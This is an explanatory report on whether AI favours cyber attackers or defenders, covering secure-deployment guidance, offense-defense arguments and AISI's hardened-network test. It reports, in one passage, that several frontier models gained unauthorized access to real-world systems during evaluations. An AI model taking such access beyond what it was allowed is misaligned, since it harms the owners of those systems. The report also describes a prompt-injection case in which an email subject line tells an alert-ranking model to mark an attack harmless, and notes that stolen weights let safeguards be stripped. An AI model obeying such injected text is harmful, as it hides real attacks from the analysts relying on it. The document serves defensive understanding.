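The people who do this work are also in short supply. CISA has lost many of its experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Nextgov's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, Andersen said that using AI would involve "a training curve" and that nothing was "a magic wand" for repairing vulnerabilities. Analysts in the 2023–24 pilot had the same training problem with much weaker tools.

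## Does AI favor attackers or defenders, and what did he think would decide it?

In late 2023 Goldstein thought that AI gave defenders an advantage, but that they would lose it if they built and ran their AI systems carelessly. Researchers and officials still disagree about which side gains more. Securing AI systems removes one way defenders could lose, but it can't alone determine which side gains more, because the AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in late 2026 exploited long-known weaknesses.

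### The argument at the Winter Summit

Goldstein made this argument at the Cyber Initiatives Group Winter Summit, most likely in December 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Initiatives Group* page lists an undated story about the summit between one on the Biden–Xi meeting of mid-November 2023 and one on the new year. The summit story also mentions Iranian probing of American water utilities, which became public in late November.

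His reasoning had four steps:

1. Defenders currently gain from AI.
2. That advantage is "very fragile", because adversaries will keep developing their own capabilities.
3. Defenders could squander it "if we don't design and deploy AI systems themselves securely".
4. Haste makes the third step more likely, because people may "unlearn" old lessons about secure software.

The Cipher Brief credits the phrase "defenders' advantage" to experts generally, not just Goldstein. They meant that AI could help defenders write and test protective code much faster, and save time and money by automating some monitoring. Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior FBI cyber official, put more weight on how AI could help attackers. She worried about "destructive attacks becoming better" and about attackers using AI to scale up.

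The published remarks don't list the lessons Goldstein had in mind, but engineers have learned, for example, to give each program only the access it needs, to check input before acting on it, and to plan for updates. Connecting an AI assistant to every employee's email for convenience violates at least the first of these.

In the third step, Goldstein said that defenders would lose their advantage if AI was insecure, but he did not say that secure AI would be enough to keep it.

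### How to run an AI system securely

At the summit, Goldstein described an effort by American and foreign agencies to set a baseline for safe AI. He probably meant the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and others had released in November 2023. The guidelines are for providers of any system that uses AI, whether they built it from scratch or on top of other companies' tools.

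NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) followed on April 15, 2024, with more detailed advice on deployment. NSA led the work, and CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were co-authors. The guidance is for organizations that take AI systems built by someone else and run them on their own premises or in a private cloud. NSA intended it to support defense contractors and owners of national security systems. It does not cover a small water utility that subscribes to an AI service run by another company.

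Suppose a bank buys a language model that ranks security alerts for its analysts, and runs it on its own servers. The agencies' advice starts with the environment around the model. The person responsible for the bank's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI tool, and the vendor should supply a threat model, which describes who might attack the tool and how. The bank then runs the model in an isolated part of its systems, behind a firewall that permits only listed connections. The tool needs to do little more than receive alerts and send rankings to the analysts' screens. With its connections limited this way, an intruder who takes it over will struggle to reach the payment system.

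Before deploying the model, the bank validates it. Staff use digital signatures and checksums to confirm that the file is the one the vendor released. They inspect it in a separate area for malicious code and test how well it resists deliberate attempts to fool it. It would also make sense to run this tool on past incidents to see whether it ranks the real attacks near the top.

The tool's interfaces, through which other programs send it data, should accept only authenticated connections. The bank should also check incoming text for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. An alert tool is very vulnerable to this because attackers write some of its input. For example, the subject line of a malicious email could contain an instruction to rank the alert as harmless. Such text is hard to filter because an instruction in ordinary English can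 be worded in so many ways. The bank would be wise to have analysts check a sample of the low-ranked alerts too.

The agencies want especially tight protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The bank should encrypt them, keep them in isolated storage, and require two authorized people to access them together. A thief who copied the weights could privately test attacks on the model until one received a low ranking, then use that attack on the bank.

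Access to the working tool should also be limited. Analysts need to see the rankings but don't need to change the model. Administrators, who can change it, should log in with multifactor authentication from computers used only for that work.

The bank also logs the tool's inputs, outputs and errors, and backs up the logs in a form that nobody can alter. A burst of nearly identical alerts may mean that someone is probing the tool to learn what it ignores.

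The agencies advise the bank to install security updates, but also to run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before it switches to a new version of the model. These recommendations conflict when the new version fixes a weakness, because the weakness stays open during testing. The agencies also advise preparing automated rollbacks so that the bank can quickly return to the last version that worked, which makes it less risky to update early.

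Like CISA's roadmap, the guidance treats AI as software, so most of these measures would be familiar to someone who had never worked with AI. The agencies also advise buyers to prefer systems that are secure by design. This is very close to Goldstein's view, but the guidance lists only agencies as authors, and there is no public evidence that he wrote any of it.

It is also voluntary, as was the approach Goldstein described in October 2023, when he told Mitchell that industry partners would help shape the separate DHS guidance for infrastructure operators. Operators may be more willing to follow advice they helped write, but those with the least money and staff are the least able to follow it.

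Later guidance has been voluntary too. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, encourages AI companies and their customers to share information about threats to AI systems. In October 2026, CISA and NSA led new guidance for developers of the most advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test those models.

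That guidance deals with the danger of AI systems gaining unauthorized access to other people's computers. Goldstein's published remarks don't mention this danger, though he did warn of people gaining unauthorized access to AI systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained such access to real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

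### The case for each side

An organization that protects its AI by following all this advice may still gain less from AI than its attackers do. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) found no single answer to which side AI will help. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. He expected AI to improve some aspects of the contest, hinder others and leave some unchanged, but called these assessments preliminary.

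The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to measure, partly because it might mean what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how far a weak country can threaten a strong one. These can move in different directions. If AI doubled the number of attacks but monitoring stopped most of them early, damage could fall while spending on defense rose. Even spending is hard to estimate. Lohn notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million.

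Lohn's lists include two seemingly contradictory arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all the defenses. Both can be true at different stages of an attack. If each attempt to enter a network has a 2% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.98^100). But if the intruder then needs five more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes all five unnoticed only 33% of the time (0.8^5).

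AI can change both calculations. Automation makes it easy to try many times, and with 1,000 attempts an attacker is practically certain to get in. But if better monitoring raises the chance of noticing each step to 40%, the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed drops to 8%. On these numbers, trying to catch intruders is more likely to succeed than trying to keep them all out, which is a good reason to invest in anomaly detection. Detection works only if someone acts on the warning before the intruder finishes.

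Defenders have another advantage at this stage because they know their own systems. They decide how to build the network, can monitor all of it, and should know which server holds the payroll data. An intruder has to search for that information and may be detected while doing so. This advantage is weaker in organizations that have lost track of their own equipment.

Defenders may also get new models first. NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute were among the few agencies with early access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. How long such a lead lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 evaluations. CISA's extra wait of about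 two months for Mythos would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead that long. AISI cautioned that its figure may not hold for the more recent jump in ability with Mythos.

Defenders' third advantage is that they can patch flaws. Once a manufacturer fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix, so one repair can protect thousands of targets. AI has sped up this part of defense. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in the autumn of 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But many organizations take weeks or months to install a fix, and attackers can also use AI on unknown flaws. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2026, Google reported that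 a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that had no patch yet. Google also feared a "deluge of vulnerabilities".

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that the newest AI might help attackers more than defenders. AI had traditionally helped defenders, it said, by letting them work at a larger scale and respond to attacks in real time. One concern was the growing cost of running the most capable models, since a defender who wants such a model to watch every system must pay to cover them all, while an attacker can aim it at a single target.

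Government officials have taken both sides. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s NSC cyber lead says AI key to future of cyberdefense* (2025) reported that Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber on President Trump's National Security Council, said in August 2025 that he "very strongly" believed AI would help defenders more. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued the opposite in September 2026, saying that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

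They may both be right, because they were discussing different uses of AI. Bulazel was talking about developers who use AI to catch flaws in their code, where a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time. Chismon was talking about automated defense, where a mistake could shut down a hospital's working systems. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can often try again. Lohn's arguments for the attackers' side include defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy.

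### The test of a hardened network

Recent tests by AISI show what AI can do for an attacker. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a much harder network, called Zero Energy, which followed many of the best practices in cyber defense and had no weak route planted for the models to find. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

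| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions made the models' job easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed the main ones:

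- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop people using them for attacks.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to signs of an intrusion.
- An error in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the machines lacked the latest patches.

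The lack of responders in the test matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders have their best opportunity when an intruder is already inside and they can notice and remove them, and the test took that away. A median of 15 hours would give an alert team a fair amount of time to do this. But GPT-6.2 Astra took almost two-thirds less time than GPT-6 Astra, and a team that checks its alerts once a day would already be too late for most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

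Other conditions may have made the test harder than real life. The simulated network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old equipment that builds up in most companies. AISI also thought a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could produce better results.

The low cost helps both attackers and defenders. A company could spend $168 to have such a model attack a copy of its own network, then fix the weaknesses the model finds. CNAS's worry about running costs applies more to constant monitoring.

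Goldstein's third step matters most for the weights of the most capable models. A criminal who uses the public version of one of these models has to get past its safeguards, but one who steals the weights could probably remove them. Protecting the weights therefore protects many people outside the company that owns them. This protection lasts until open-weight models can do the same things.

### Old weaknesses in ordinary systems

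For most of 2026, patches rose much faster than attacks. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. But on November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers relied largely on hacking software designed for red teams, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

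Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" earlier that month. In *Cyber chief*, the agency attributed much of the exposure to organizations buying "tech on the cheap".

This limits what deploying AI securely can achieve. Suppose the bank with the alert tool follows every measure in the 2024 guidance but hasn't updated one of its remote-access servers for a year. An attacker can enter through that server without touching the AI. The tool may put the resulting alert at the top of the list, but that helps only if an analyst sees it and acts in time. Now suppose the bank has updated the server but left the AI tool open to tampering. An intruder who gets in some other way could make the tool rank the evidence as harmless. Goldstein argued that defenders can lose their advantage if their AI is insecure. To have that advantage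 at all, they also need to fix old vulnerabilities in their other systems.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, took this into account in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy by Carol Kuntz. The strategy advises organizations to patch their vulnerabilities first, then set up AI that watches for attacks and new flaws and fixes problems quickly. According to CSIS's introduction to a podcast about the strategy, Kuntz has also argued that powerful models alone are not enough.

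CSIS wanted a coalition of private companies, ideally brought together by the government, to help secure the most fragile parts of the system: free and open-source software, small and medium-sized businesses, and old networks and industrial control systems. Gold Eagle, the federal scheme for coordinating repairs, addresses some of this. Industrial control systems are probably the hardest to help, because an operator may have to stop a plant to update them. The operator has to weigh a guaranteed loss of production against an attack that may never come, but waiting is more dangerous when AI makes attacks easier to carry out.
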